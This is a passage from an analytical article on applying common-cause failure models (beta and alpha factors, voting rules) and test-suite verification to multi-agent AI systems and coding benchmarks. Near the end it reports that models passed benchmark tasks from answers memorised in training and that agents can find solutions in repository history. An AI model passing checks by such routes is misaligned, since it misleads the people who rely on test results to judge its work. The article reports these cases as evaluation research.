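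Alpha factors count events, whereas beta counts the failures of individual agents. The 100 events contain 80 + 24 + 24 = 128 individual failures, and 48 of these were shared, so beta is 48/128, or 0.375. If each agent fails on 10% of tasks, that 10% divides in the same proportions:

- 6.25% from private causes;
- 1.875% from causes that defeat the agent and one other;
- 1.875% from causes that defeat all three.

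Each agent has two possible partners, so any given pair fails together on about 0.94% of tasks. The three pairs account for 2.8% of tasks, and failures of all three agents add another 1.9%. Shared causes therefore make a majority of the agents fail on 4.7% of tasks, and separate events that happen to coincide raise the total to about 5.7%.

| Model | Majority fails | All three fail |
|---|---|---|
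| All failures independent | 2.8% | 0.1% |
| Beta factor of 0.375 | 4.9% | 3.8% |
| Alpha factors | 5.7% | 2.1% |

For this log, the beta-factor model underestimates how often shared faults defeat a majority vote and overestimates how often they defeat a unanimous vote. The log contains 20 shared events, which caused 48 failures. All 20 would defeat a majority vote, but only 8 would defeat a unanimous vote. The model treats the 48 failures as 16 events in which all three agents failed, so it predicts 16 defeats for either rule.

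The shared document produces the same kind of error, because an agent sometimes gets the right answer despite a wrong document. About 49% of each agent's failures occur on tasks with a wrong document. Using 0.49 as beta gives a majority-vote failure rate of 5.2%, compared with the true rate of 5.5%. It also gives a 4.5% chance that all three agents fail, compared with the true figure of 3.7%.

The multiple Greek letter model describes the same log by starting from one failed agent. Beta is the probability that the cause of its failure also made at least one other agent fail, which is again 0.375. Gamma is the probability that a cause that made at least two agents fail also made a third fail. In the log, 24 of the 48 shared failures came from events that hit all three agents, so gamma is 0.5. A group of four agents needs another parameter, delta. For three agents, the model gives the same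 probabilities as the alpha factors. Ma and colleagues report that nuclear risk assessments rely mainly on these two models. Alpha factors have the advantage that analysts can calculate them directly from event counts.

The Norwegian PDS method instead corrects a single beta to suit the voting rule. Its handbook, *Reliability Prediction Method for Safety Instrumented Systems* (Hauge, Lundteigen and colleagues, 2010), describes it as widely used in Norway's petroleum industry. SINTEF explains that beta in this method is the probability that, when one particular component fails, another particular component fails with it. This matches the ordinary beta for a pair of components but not for larger groups. In the log, the PDS beta is 36/128, or about 0.28. Each agent has about 43 failures on average, and a particular partner fails with it in 12 of them. In 4 of those 12, only that pair fails,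 and in the other 8, all three agents fail.

A configuration factor adjusts beta for the number of components that must fail to defeat the system. If two agents have failed from a shared cause, b is the probability that the third fails too. In the log, b is 24/36, or two-thirds. The factor for all three agents failing is b. For a majority vote it is 3 − 2b, because there are three pairs that could fail, and adding their probabilities counts each failure of all three agents three times instead of once. Multiplying each factor by the beta of 0.28 and the 10% failure rate gives 4.7% for the majority and 1.9% for all three, the same as the shared parts calculated from the alpha factors. An engineer can therefore compare voting rules by changing only the factor.

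These models usually assume that the components are interchangeable and that every pair is equally likely to fail together. That describes the five coding agents poorly, because agents 1 and 2 shared a cache and agents 4 and 5 shared credentials. When the operator knows which agents share what, a fault tree with a separate event for each shared resource describes the system better than an average over all pairs.

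INL's cause-specific method calculates a set of alpha factors for each cause. Suppose document errors caused 20 of the 100 events in the log, including 6 of the 8 in which all three agents failed. The alpha factor for all three failing would then be 0.30 for document errors and 0.025 for all other causes combined, so the operator would start with the documents. For reactors, however, the alpha factors for each cause are based on pooled data from dissimilar components, and Ma and colleagues currently prefer alpha factors based on the type of component.

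### The vote on chemical hazard statements

Tunctürk and colleagues applied a beta-factor model to their system for reading chemical-hazard pages. They tested GPT-5-mini, Gemini-2.5-Flash and the small open-weight model Qwen2.5-VL-3B ten times each on each of nine substances. They excluded three of the 270 calls because of server errors, leaving 267. No model failed on the two substances with a single hazard statement.

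Their calculation includes the possibility that the voter, the program that counts the votes, fails. If V is the probability of this and M is the probability that at least two agents fail, the system's failure probability is

V + (1 − V) × M

Adding agents can reduce M but not V. In the earlier example with a beta of 0.3, a voter that failed on 1% of tasks would raise the failure rate from 4.4% to 5.4%. A test suite that chooses between attempts can add errors in the same way.

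The researchers applied the shared fraction to the failure rate of the strongest model, since a cause that defeats all three models cannot occur more often than the strongest one fails. They also assumed that 80% of the substances in real use would have two or more hazard statements. The table gives the resulting failure rates for the vote, as ranges because the researchers tried many different prior assumptions about the models' reliability:

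| Shared fraction | Voter never fails | Voter fails 0.1% | Voter fails 5% | Voter fails 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.5–6.1% | 3.6–6.2% | 8.3–10.8% | 13.1–15.5% |
| 0.5 | 3.5–6.5% | 3.6–6.6% | 8.3–11.2% | 13.1–15.9% |
| 1 | 3.5–7.1% | 3.6–7.2% | 8.3–11.8% | 13.1–16.4% |

The corresponding range was 0.05–3.6% for the best model alone and 8.2–12.6% for the middle one. The results depend heavily on the voter's reliability and very little on the shared fraction. The strongest model fails so rarely that even attributing all its failures to shared causes adds little. Shared faults could still be harmful, because the saved pages contained no shared error that could have made the model fail more often.

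Tunctürk and colleagues chose a range of values for the table's shared fraction and voter failure rate, rather than measuring them, to see how the result would change. They suggest estimating both from data in future work.

The vote did not clearly beat the best model because the two weaker models could outvote it. On substances with several statements, they failed about 10% and 43% of the time. If those failures were independent, both would fail together in about 4.3% of runs and outvote even a perfect model. At these rates, voting would improve on the best model only if that model failed more than about 8% of the time. An operator should therefore compare a vote with the best single agent, as Tunctürk and colleagues recommend, rather than with the average one.

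The actual votes did better than the calculation predicted. If the models had failed independently, both weaker models would have failed in the same run about three times. They never did, and the vote masked 36 of the 37 individual failures. This is weak evidence about how the models' errors are related, because all of Gemini's failures came from one substance and all of Qwen's from three others. If those substances were chosen at random from the seven, there would be a four-in-seven chance of no overlap.

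When the researchers treated each substance as one observation instead of ten, the range for the best model widened to 0.4–33.5% and the range for the vote to 4.8–40.7%. These ranges overlap so much that the experiment cannot show which is more reliable.

The calculation left out the cause of the only failed vote. In one run on acetone, a server error removed Gemini's answer, so the two remaining models had to agree on each statement, and one statement was lost because Qwen omitted it. A system that normally tolerates one mistaken agent may not do so when another is unavailable, so the analyst also needs to model how the system votes when an answer is missing.

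### Can a vote tolerate an error correlation of 0.99?

Hauge and colleagues warn that uncritical reliability calculations can produce extremely good but highly unrealistic figures. *The Six Sigma Agent* (Patel, Surendira and colleagues, 2026) provides an example. It proposes dividing work into small steps and having five agents vote on each one, adding more, up to 13, when the vote is close. Its target is the Six Sigma manufacturing standard of 3.4 defects per million.

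If each agent errs on 5% of steps and the errors are independent, a majority of five errs on about 0.12% and a majority of 13 on about one step in a million. Patel and colleagues then consider correlated errors. A correlation of 0 means that the agents' errors are unrelated, and a correlation of 1 means that the agents always err together. With r for the correlation, p for one agent's error rate and P for the vote's error rate under independence, their formula for the vote is

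(1 − r) × P + r × p

This is very close to the beta-factor model. On a fraction r of the steps, all the agents succeed or fail together, so voting cannot help. The error rate therefore cannot fall below r × p, however many agents vote. For 13 agents that each err on 5% of steps, the formula gives:

| Correlation | Errors per million steps |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 |
| 0.01 | 500 |
| 0.08 | 4,000 |
| 0.99 | 49,500 |

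A single agent would make 50,000 errors per million, so at a correlation of 0.99 the vote would prevent almost none of them. Yet according to the paper, 11 agents could meet the Six Sigma target with a correlation of about 0.99.

The conclusion comes from a mistake in rearranging the formula. If T is the target error rate, the largest tolerable correlation is (T − P) / (p − P). The paper has p − T in the numerator instead of T − P. Since T and P are tiny compared with p, the paper's version gives nearly 1 for almost any large vote. With the correct version, a vote of 13 agents could tolerate a correlation of only about 0.00005. A vote of 11 could not tolerate any, because it would be wrong 5.8 times per million even if the agents' errors were independent.

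Patel and colleagues report a correlation of about 0.08 between models from different families and call it well below the tolerable level. Their formula gives about 4,000 errors per million at that correlation, more than a thousand times the target. Voting would still help, since a single agent would make over 12 times as many errors. But the paper reports a 14,700-fold improvement, based on an error rate of 3.4 per million. Its appendix shows that this rate comes from the formula for independent errors, not from a count of mistakes. The rate doesn't match that formula either, which gives about 1 per million for 13 agents.

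The paper also wrongly presents its correlation formula as an upper limit on the vote's error rate. In the shared-document example, the correlation between two agents' failures is about 0.41, which gives a limit of 5.2%, but the vote fails on 5.5% of tasks. Two systems with the same correlation between pairs of agents can differ in how often a majority fails, because the correlation does not measure how often a third agent fails with the other two.

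Patel and colleagues acknowledge that voting cannot correct a systematic error that all the agents share. Under their formula, meeting the target at a correlation of 0.08 would require each agent to make no more than about 43 errors per million steps before voting.

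## Estimating the common-cause share from data

The calculations so far used an assumed value of beta. Engineers estimate it by scoring a design against a checklist or by counting failures in operating records. Developers of agents can do both, and they can also plant faults, which is rarely possible in a working reactor.

### Scoring a design with a checklist

A new plant has no failure history, so its designers must estimate beta without one. Annex D of part 6 of IEC 61508, the International Electrotechnical Commission's standard for electronic safety systems, provides a scoring method. *A Proposal for Enhancing IEC 61508 Methodology for the β-Factor Estimation* (Govardhan Rao, Castellanos-Ardila and Punnekkat, 2024) describes the 2010 version. An engineer answers 37 questions about eight kinds of defence, such as separation, diversity and training. The questions include whether the signal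 cables of redundant channels run separately and whether different people maintain each channel at different times. The answers earn points, and the total determines beta. For a pair of redundant sensors or valves, beta ranges from 1% for the best scores to 10% for the worst.

The method produces one beta for failures that automatic diagnostics detect and another for failures they miss. The engineer multiplies each beta by the rate of the failures it covers and adds the results. For agents, the same split would separate faults that produce an error message from silent ones.

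Govardhan Rao and colleagues object that the standard does not explain where the points come from, so nobody can tell how many points a new question should carry. Their version adds 33 questions, mostly about people and programmable controllers. It starts from a maximum beta of 10%, 20% or 30%, depending on the strength of the company's safety culture. Those figures also rest on judgement.

A draft revision, IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2025), keeps the scoring tables and adds methods for redundant parts on one circuit board and for complex chips. It also adds guidance on estimating failure rates from field data with confidence intervals. The annex still covers only hardware failures. The draft says the probability of systematic failures, such as those caused by mistakes in a specification, cannot in general be quantified.

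Most shared faults among agents are systematic in this sense. An operator can reuse the questions, such as whether the agents search different indexes or whether different people wrote the prompt and the tests. The points aren't useful, because nobody has compared them with agent failures.

### Counting failures in operating records

For its field study of safety equipment, SINTEF reviewed about 12,000 maintenance notifications from six oil and gas installations. The researchers discussed the failures with plant staff and sorted them into independent and shared failures. The counts below cover dangerous failures that automatic diagnostics missed, the closest hardware equivalent of silent faults. These were usually found during a test or when someone needed the equipment.

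| Equipment | Undetected failures | Shared failures | Raw share | New beta | Earlier beta |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shutdown valves | 279 | 68 | 24% | 12% | 5% |
| Fire dampers | 44 | 23 | 52% | 20% | 5% |
| Pressure safety valves | 148 | 32 | 22% | 11% | 5% |
| Gas detectors | 74 | 20 | 27% | 15% | 7% |
| Process transmitters | 112 | 32 | 29% | 15% | 6% |

Every new beta is more than twice the earlier value from a 2013 handbook, and all exceed 10%, the highest value the 2010 checklist gives for a pair. SINTEF concluded that earlier reliability predictions may have been too optimistic.

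The new betas are about half the raw shares, probably in large part because the PDS method defines beta as the chance that a particular other component fails along with one that has failed. Suppose one cause disables 3 valves in a group of 40. The raw share counts all three failures as shared, but when one of those valves failed, any particular other valve had only a 2-in-39 chance of failing with it. Anyone using a published beta therefore needs to check how it was defined.

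The installations also differed widely. Some had no shared failures for certain equipment, while in others a very large fraction of failures were shared. An average over six installations may describe none of them well, and a beta estimated from another company's agents would be at least as doubtful.

### The NRC's event database

Idaho National Laboratory maintains a database of common-cause events at US reactors for the NRC. To estimate alpha factors, analysts start from a prior, which is an initial estimate based on pooled experience, and adjust it using the events recorded for a particular kind of component. Ma and colleagues report how many events the database holds:

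| Period | All common-cause events | Per year | Complete common-cause events |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1997–2001 | 164 | 32.8 | 25 |
| 2002–2006 | 106 | 21.2 | 23 |
| 2007–2011 | 78 | 15.6 | 14 |
| 2012–2016 | 44 | 8.8 | 5 |
| 2017–2020 | 13 | 3.3 | 2 |

The last period is a year shorter than the others, but the yearly rate still fell by about 90%. The alpha factors for shared failures may not have fallen, because they are fractions of all failure events and would have stayed the same if independent failures became rarer at the same pace. The decline makes alpha factors harder to estimate, and Ma and colleagues call it one of the biggest challenges for future updates.

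NUREG/CR-5485 gives cautious screening values for a first estimate without data. For a pair of components, it attributes 10% of each one's failure probability to shared causes if technicians test both at the same time, and 5% if they stagger the tests. Staggering helps because technicians who find a failure in one component then check the other. If the tests are evenly spaced, they discover a shared failure in half the time on average. An operator could similarly send a test query through a different agent each day, instead of through every agent once a week.

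The fraction of failures that are shared also depends on the cause. Ma and colleagues found that the prior alpha factors for environmental causes, such as heat or debris, are about two to three times the generic ones. Those for design errors are 40–80% higher than the generic ones, and those for causes inside a component, such as wear, are about half. For pairs of motor-driven pumps that fail to start, both pumps fail in 1.1% of all failure events, but in 3.5% of those with an environmental cause. This is to be expected, since heat reaches everything in a room while a worn bearing affects one pump. Similarly, a stale search index can affect every agent that uses it, while one agent's private misreading affects only that agent.

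*Review of the Causal Alpha Factor Method* (Wishart, Kiper and Beckton, 2026) criticises this division by cause. The database allows one cause per event, but real failures often have several. In one textbook example, a pump fails in humid air both because a steam leak filled the room and maintenance workers had not sealed the pump's control cabinet. The recorded cause can also depend on who filled in the form, and records of the same failure sometimes disagree.

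The category for unknown causes contains 2 shared events and about 438 independent ones. Wishart and colleagues suspect that this imbalance comes from record-keeping, perhaps because analysts spend more time on shared failures. If so, many independent failures are missing from the categories for known causes, which makes those causes look more likely to produce shared failures than they are. An operator who investigates only the tasks on which several agents failed would introduce the same bias.

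For extreme environmental stress, the alpha factor for a pair is 0.219, about ten times the average. Wishart and colleagues want to remove these failures from the alpha factors and model them as consequences of a particular event, such as debris blocking a plant's water intake. They warn that dividing the data so finely by cause leaves little in each category. The error factor measures how far the true value could lie from the estimate, and it exceeds 20 for about a quarter of the cause-specific estimates. They regard such estimates as undetermined.

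### A count for three agents

Suppose three agents each attempt the same 200 tasks. On 40 tasks exactly one agent fails, on 10 exactly two fail, and on 6 all three fail. That makes 40 + 20 + 18 = 78 individual failures in 600 attempts, so an agent fails 13% of the time on average.

The simplest estimate treats every joint failure as common-cause. Joint failures account for 38 of the 78 individual failures, which gives a beta of 0.49. But some joint failures would happen by coincidence. With independent failures, the expected number of tasks on which exactly two agents fail is

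200 × 3 × 0.13² × 0.87 ≈ 9

and the expected number on which all three fail is

200 × 0.13³ ≈ 0.4

Coincidence could therefore explain nearly all the double failures but hardly any of the triple ones. The roughly 5.6 excess triple failures are 2.8% of tasks. Dividing that by the 13% failure rate gives a beta of about 0.21. An exact fit gives 0.22, because attributing some failures to a shared cause leaves fewer private failures to coincide.

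| Number of agents that fail | Independent | Beta 0.49 | Beta 0.22 | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 59 | 35 | 49 | 40 |
| Two | 9 | 3 | 6 | 10 |
| Three | 0.4 | 13 | 6 | 6 |

A beta of 0.49 predicts twice as many triple failures as the agents had, but too few double failures. These errors nearly cancel when counting lost majority votes, so it predicts 15, close to the actual 16. A beta of 0.22 predicts 12. The extra double failures may be due to chance, or some faults may affect only two agents, in which case alpha factors would describe them better.

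Six triple failures are also too few for a precise estimate. The 95% confidence interval for their long-run rate runs from 1.1% to 6.4% of tasks. If the agents' failure rate is 13%, beta could be from about 0.07 to 0.49. With 800 tasks and the same proportions, the range would narrow to between 0.14 and 0.34.

### Hard tasks and shared faults look alike

The 200 tasks could have produced these counts without any shared fault. Suppose each agent fails two-thirds of the time on 20 hard tasks and 7% of the time on the 180 easy ones, and that the agents fail independently on any given task. The expected numbers of single, double and triple failures are then 37, 11 and 6, which match the observed 40, 10 and 6 better than the numbers expected under either beta.

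He and Yu give the general formula behind this. The covariance between two agents' failures, which measures how far they fail together more often than by chance, has two parts. One is the average covariance that remains once the analyst knows whether the shared cause is present. The other arises because the cause changes both agents' failure rates at once. When only the second part matters and both agents are affected equally, it equals

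w × (1 − w) × (difference in failure rates)²

where w is the share of tasks on which the condition holds. In the earlier example, a document was wrong in 5% of tasks and raised each agent's failure rate from 5% to 90%, which gives a covariance of 0.034. For the hard tasks, w is 10% and the failure rate rises from 7% to 67%, which gives 0.032. The formula works the same way for a hard task as for a wrong document, so the covariance cannot show which one the operator has.

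Repeating the runs does not separate them either, because the agents will keep failing in both cases. Repeats also add less evidence than the same number of independent observations would. The 267 valid calls in the chemical-hazard experiment covered only nine substances, and Tunctürk and colleagues put the effective sample size between 9 and 267.

Agreement on the same wrong answer suggests a common cause, especially if the answer appears in an outdated document the agents share. But agents may also agree because a hard task has one tempting wrong answer, so the operator still needs to change the document and check whether their answers change.

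### Swapping an input and injecting a fault

An operator who suspects that the shared documents cause failures can rerun all 200 tasks twice, once with the original collection and once with a separately maintained one. The tasks, models and prompts stay the same, so the tasks should be equally hard in both runs. Suppose all three agents fail on 6 tasks with the original documents and on only 2 of those tasks with the replacements. That suggests the original documents caused about 4 of the triple failures.

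The operator needs the second run with the original documents because agents vary from run to run, and some failures would disappear even without the swap. Repeating only the failed tasks would also miss any new failures caused by the replacement documents. Even a clean comparison may rest on few cases. If the swap had no effect and each of the four changed tasks was equally likely to improve or worsen, all four would still improve one time in 16.

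The operator can also do the reverse and inject a fault, by taking tasks that the agents usually get right, changing a figure in the shared document and counting how many agents then fail. He and Yu use the same logic to define formally when a fault matters to an agent. Changing the fault while other faults stay fixed must change whether the agent's judgement is right. They note that a log cannot establish this because it records only what reached the agent. They have switched faults on and off only for their simulated reviewers.

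An injection test measures the harm a fault does when it is present. The operator has to check a random sample of real documents to find out how often the fault occurs. In the earlier document example, a majority of three failed on 97.2% of tasks with the wrong document and on 0.7% with the right one. The operator can calculate how much wrong documents add to the failure rate, without using beta, by multiplying the difference by the 5% of tasks that had a wrong document. The result is 4.8 percentage points of the total 5.5% failure rate.

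The injected errors should resemble real ones. Agents may notice a price that is a thousand times too high but accept last year's price, so a test that used only obvious errors would make the system look safer than it is.

### What 67 models missed together

*When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Josef Chen, June 2026), the 67-model study mentioned earlier, reports a much larger count of joint failures. It uses "beta" for the share of questions that every model gets wrong, whereas the beta factor is a fraction of one part's failures. On the mathematics problems, Chen's beta was 17 out of 330, or 5.2%, with a 95% interval of 3.0% to 8.1%. The best model missed about 54 problems, so these 17 made up nearly a third of its errors. That third is still not a beta factor in the engineering sense, because the problems may simply have been hard for every model.

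Chen's figure caps the accuracy of any vote or selector at 94.8% on these problems, because choosing among the models' answers cannot help when every model is wrong. The best single model reached 83.6%.

Chen also tested whether the correlations between pairs of models' failures could predict how often all 67 models would fail on the same problem. They predicted 2.3% of problems, less than half the observed rate. An earlier version of the analysis correlated the models' right and wrong marks directly and predicted only 0.16%, so the observed rate appeared to be 32 times the expected one. The corrected version, which gives the 2.3% figure, estimates the correlation between the models' underlying tendencies to fail.

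An example adapted from Chen's proof shows that pairwise failure rates don't determine how often a majority vote fails. Suppose each of three agents fails on half the tasks, and each pair fails together on a quarter. In one system that fits these rates, exactly two agents fail on 75% of tasks and none fail on the rest. In another, exactly one agent fails on 75% of tasks and all three fail on the remaining 25%. A majority vote fails on 75% of tasks in the first system and 25% in the second. Operators should therefore count triple failures directly. In Chen's data, the gap between predicted and counted failures was small for small groups and grew as models were added, so the gap matters less for three agents than for 67.

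Wrong reference answers could account for some of the 17 mathematics problems. For a separate programming test, Chen kept only the 63 problems whose accepted solution passed the grader. All 18 models tested still failed on 5 of them, so wrong reference answers don't explain every joint failure. The paper describes no similar check for the mathematics problems. The correlations predicted seven or eight joint failures on those, so ten wrong reference answers would be enough to explain the excess.

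This many errors would not be unusual. *ASyMOB* (2025) reports labelling and formatting error rates of up to 5–10% in existing mathematical benchmarks. *Are Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) found an error in MATH, the source of Chen's problems, where the wrong answer had been extracted from a correct original solution.

Estimates of how many joint failures come from wrong answer keys vary widely. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) tested 103 image-recognition models and found that 42% to 48% of the errors made by the five most accurate were on images flagged as mislabelled. *Physics* (2025) independently derived answers to 157 problems that two models had missed in the same way, and confirmed errors in only 6 of the reference answers, about 4%. Wrong keys are probably more common among problems that 67 models all miss, because the strongest models would solve many problems that are merely hard. Checking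 17 problems by hand would settle the question.

The number of questions that every model fails also depends on the question format. When 18 models answered 79 graduate-level science questions without answer options, all of them failed on 10, or 12.7%. When the same questions were multiple-choice, at least one model answered each question correctly, partly because models can guess. Five models graded the free-form answers, and the count depended on how Chen combined their verdicts. Accepting an answer if any judge approved it reduced the count from 10 to 3, while requiring unanimous approval raised it to 19. An operator should therefore estimate joint failures using the same answer format and grader as the real system.

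### Estimates for a system that keeps changing

A serious objection to these estimates is that agents have no stable failure record. The NRC pools 15 years of data and updates its estimates every five years, which is reasonable for pumps, which change slowly. But a company may change its agents' model, prompt and tools several times a year, and a vendor may change a model without changing its name. Tunctürk and colleagues, for example, could identify two of their three models only by general names, with no dated version.

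Agents, however, are much quicker and cheaper to test than pumps. A developer can rerun 200 tasks after each change instead of waiting years for failures. Chen's main tests of the 67 models cost about $111 in fees.

When the model or the document collection changes, the operator may need to repeat only one of the two measurements. If the model changes, the operator needs to repeat the injection test but can keep the error rate found by checking the documents. If the document collection changes, the operator should check a new sample but can keep the injection results as long as the new errors are of a similar kind. A single beta estimated from joint failures combines the error rate with the agents' response to errors, so it becomes out of date when either the model or the collection changes.

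Older results can serve as a prior for the new version, much as the NRC uses pooled data, but with little new data the prior largely determines the answer. Reporting a range over many priors, as Tunctürk and colleagues did, shows how much the choice of prior matters. They also varied the mix of tasks. When they let the share of substances with a single hazard statement vary from 5% to 35%, instead of fixing it at 20%, the range for the vote's failure rate widened from 2.6 to 3.8 percentage points. These ranges leave out sampling error, so an operator should report a confidence interval as well.

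The objection is strongest for rare faults. If a fault never appears in 200 randomly chosen tasks, it could still affect up to about 1.5% of tasks, at 95% confidence. Ruling out a rate above one in a thousand would take about 3,000 tasks without the fault, and a system that changes every month may never complete that many test tasks in one version. Injecting the fault can still show what it would do, but analysts have to judge how often it would occur.

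## Checking the test suite that judges every attempt

When several agents write code for one task, the system usually tests all their attempts with the same test suite. Each agent produces a patch (a set of changes to the code). The system applies each patch to a clean copy of the repository, runs the tests and returns a patch that passes. A single fault in the suite can therefore make the final result wrong.

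A test suite can err in two ways. It can accept a wrong patch (a false pass), often because no test covers the behaviour the patch breaks, such as billing in the earlier inventory. It can also reject a correct patch (a false rejection), for example because a test calls a function by a name the agents never saw.

Wu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Patch correctness in automated program repair*, call a patch "plausible" if it passes a given test suite and "correct" only if it meets the requirement. The operator sees only which patches are plausible and has to work out how many of them are correct.

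### How much a pass is worth

Let p be the share of attempts that are correct, a the pass rate of correct attempts and b the pass rate of wrong ones. Of all attempts, a fraction pa are correct and pass, and a fraction (1 − p)b are wrong and pass. The chance that a passing attempt is correct is therefore

pa / (pa + (1 − p)b)

Suppose p is 0.3, a is 0.95 and b is 0.10. Out of 1,000 attempts, 300 are correct, and 285 of those pass. The other 700 are wrong, and 70 of those pass. So 285 of the 355 passing attempts, or about 80%, are correct.

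The number of attempts does not appear in the formula. Extra attempts raise the chance that at least one passes, but not the chance that a passing attempt is correct. The table assumes that the attempts are independent and that the system picks at random among those that pass.

| Attempts | At least one is correct | System returns a correct patch | System returns a wrong patch | Nothing passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
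| 1 | 30% | 28.5% | 7.0% | 64.5% |
| 3 | 66% | 58.7% | 14.4% | 26.8% |
| 5 | 83% | 71.3% | 17.5% | 11.2% |
| 10 | 97% | 79.3% | 19.5% | 1.2% |
| 20 | 99.9% | 80.3% | 19.7% | 0.02% |

Going from one attempt to ten is clearly worthwhile here, although it nearly triples the number of wrong patches the system returns. Going from ten to twenty achieves almost nothing, because ten attempts nearly always include a correct patch and the remaining errors occur when the suite fails to identify it.

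The same formula is easier to use when written as odds. Before testing, the odds that an attempt is correct are p to 1 − p, and a pass multiplies them by a/b, which is 9.5 in this example. Halving b doubles the multiplier and raises the chance that a passing attempt is correct from 80% to 89%. Eliminating false rejections, so that a is 1, raises it only to 81%. The result also depends on the starting odds. If only 5% of attempts are correct, only a third of those that pass the same suite are correct.

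### Tasks that no correct patch can pass

On some tasks the tests reject every correct answer, so a is zero. If this is true of 15 tasks in 100, the system can solve at most 85, however many attempts it makes.

Those 15 tasks can also produce wrong results. If the other figures stay the same and the agents make 20 attempts at each task, the system returns about 68 correct patches and 17 wrong ones on the 85 sound tasks. On the other 15, each attempt has a 7% chance of producing a wrong patch that passes, so the chance that at least one passes in 20 attempts is about 77%. That adds 11 or 12 more wrong patches. Repairing the tests for these 15 tasks would add about 12 correct results, while doubling the number of attempts would add none.

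A task with impossible tests looks much like one that is too hard for the agents. *Fewer Bits, More Tries* (2026) separates three reasons why using model-written tests to choose among many programs can fail. The selection rule may waste information in the test results, which lost 4 to 8 percentage points on four benchmarks. The tests may not distinguish correct programs from wrong ones, which was common on the BigCodeBench benchmark. Or there may be no correct program to choose, which was the case for 57% of the LiveCodeBench tasks even after 500 attempts. The remedies are a better rule, better tests and a better model, respectively. However, the benchmark's own tests decided which programs were correct, so a benchmark task with impossible tests would also count as having no correct program.

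### The limits of trying again

The argument about the ceiling comes from *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024). At the time, some researchers hoped that a weak model could match a strong one by trying again until its code passed. The study used two collections of short programming tasks, HumanEval and MBPP. It used their original tests as the verifier, then used much larger suites, HumanEval+ and MBPP+, to check which of the passing programs were correct. Each model wrote at least 200 programs per HumanEval task and 50 per MBPP task.

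The weaker the model, the larger the share of its programs that failed the larger suite after passing the original tests. For many of the models, this share was so large that even unlimited attempts could not have matched one attempt by GPT-4o, the strongest model in the study. In one task, the program had to return the positive numbers in a list. One model's program also cut off everything after the decimal point, but it passed because the original tests contained only whole numbers.

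Stroebl and colleagues then gave each correct program a value of 1 and each false pass a penalty. When the penalty was 4, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four models they examined, even though extra attempts carried no penalty. The best number was low because tasks differ in difficulty. Easy tasks usually produce a pass within a few attempts, so the tasks that remain after several rejections are mostly hard ones, where a pass is more likely to be wrong.

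Their figures for one small model show how quickly this happens. They classed 58% of tasks as easy, where the model had an 87% chance of writing a correct program, and the rest as hard, where it had a 13% chance. A quarter of wrong programs passed the tests. By the formula above, a program that passes is correct 96% of the time on an easy task and 37% of the time on a hard one. If accepting a wrong program does as much harm as accepting a correct one does good, a second attempt still helps on average, but a third does more harm than good.

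The verifier in that study never rejected a correct program. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) adds false rejections and proves that the success rate on a task levels off at pa/(pa + (1 − p)b), where p is the probability that an attempt is correct, and a and b are the probabilities that the verifier accepts a correct attempt and an incorrect one. The proof assumes that attempts at the same task are independent. Agents that copy one error from a shared document violate this assumption, so extra attempts help less than the formula predicts.

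An average b can mislead, because the formula applies to one task at a time. An average of 10% might mean that every wrong patch has a one-in-ten chance of passing, or that the tests catch every wrong patch on 90% of tasks and none on the rest. In the second case, with many attempts and the same p and a as before, the system succeeds on nearly all of the well-tested tasks and about 29% of the others, or 93% overall. Iyengar found a pattern like the second in the public tests of CodeContests, a set of competition problems. On most problems no wrong program passed, but on a few problems many did. An operator whose suite has this pattern should look for the few poorly tested tasks before trying to improve every test.

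Iyengar's main aim was to help developers divide a budget between attempts, models and checks. The method, SPLIT, fits the formula to a small labelled pilot, typically 8 to 64 attempts per task. Iyengar tested it on public data from seven benchmarks, 26 models and 175 agent systems. Its choices came within 0.8 percentage points of the best choice in hindsight, while every fixed rule, such as always using the strongest model, lost at least 2.5 points in some setting.

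On SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software problems, a model judged whether each patch was good enough. With only one attempt per problem, this filter lowered the success rate from 32.5% to 25.1%, because the judge rejected correct patches and there was no second attempt to fall back on. A strict verifier made sense only with about four or more attempts.

The other result is that repeating a check does not always help. On a set of mathematics problems, taking the majority of nine judge calls instead of using one raised the acceptance of correct answers from 93.1% to 95.5%, but also raised the acceptance of wrong answers from 50.7% to 53.4%. The ratio a/b fell slightly, so the extra calls did not help. A third of the wrong answers were accepted by at least six of the eight judges. On graduate-level science questions, where the judges agreed less often on wrong answers, nine calls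 did help.

The two papers' findings about strong models are compatible because they measured different things. Stroebl and colleagues measured the share of passing programs that were wrong, and found that false passes are a bigger problem for weak models. Iyengar measured b, the share of wrong programs that passed, and found that on HumanEval it rose from 1.5% for one of the weakest models to 31% for GPT-4o. A strong model makes fewer mistakes, but they are harder to catch. For example, if a model is right 90% of the time and b is 31%, about 97% of its passing programs are correct. If a model is right 10% of the time and b is 1.5%, about 88% are correct. Because b depends on both the suite and the model, an operator has to measure it again after changing the model.

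### Two audits of coding benchmarks

In 2026 OpenAI audited two benchmarks that had been widely used to compare coding agents. Both take real problems from the history of software projects. The agent receives a description of the problem and the code from before the fix, and its patch has to pass tests that the project's developers wrote for their own fix.

The February audit, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), covered 138 of the benchmark's 500 problems. These were the ones that OpenAI's model o3 did not solve consistently in 64 runs. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each problem, and another team checked every flaw they reported. They found serious flaws in 59.4% of the 138:

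- in 35.5%, the tests demanded implementation details that the description did not require;
- in 18.8%, the tests checked functions that the description did not mention;
- in 5.1%, there was some other flaw.

One example comes from pylint, a program that checks Python code. The task was to produce diagrams that take account of type hints. The tests imported a function called `get_annotation`, which was not named in the task description, so a patch that solved the problem without a function of that name failed with an import error. In another example, from the mathematics library sympy, the developers had fixed three problems in one change, but the description covered only one. Models often fixed that problem correctly and then failed the tests for the other two.

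Nearly all agents that work only from the description would fail such tasks, however many agents there were. Some models passed anyway because they had seen the answer in training. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required an `edit_only` parameter, and the model's reasoning shows that it had learned the parameter from the release notes of a later version. Agents can also find solutions left in the repository's history, which is a fault of the environment. In both cases, a pass is weak evidence that the agent could solve a new problem.

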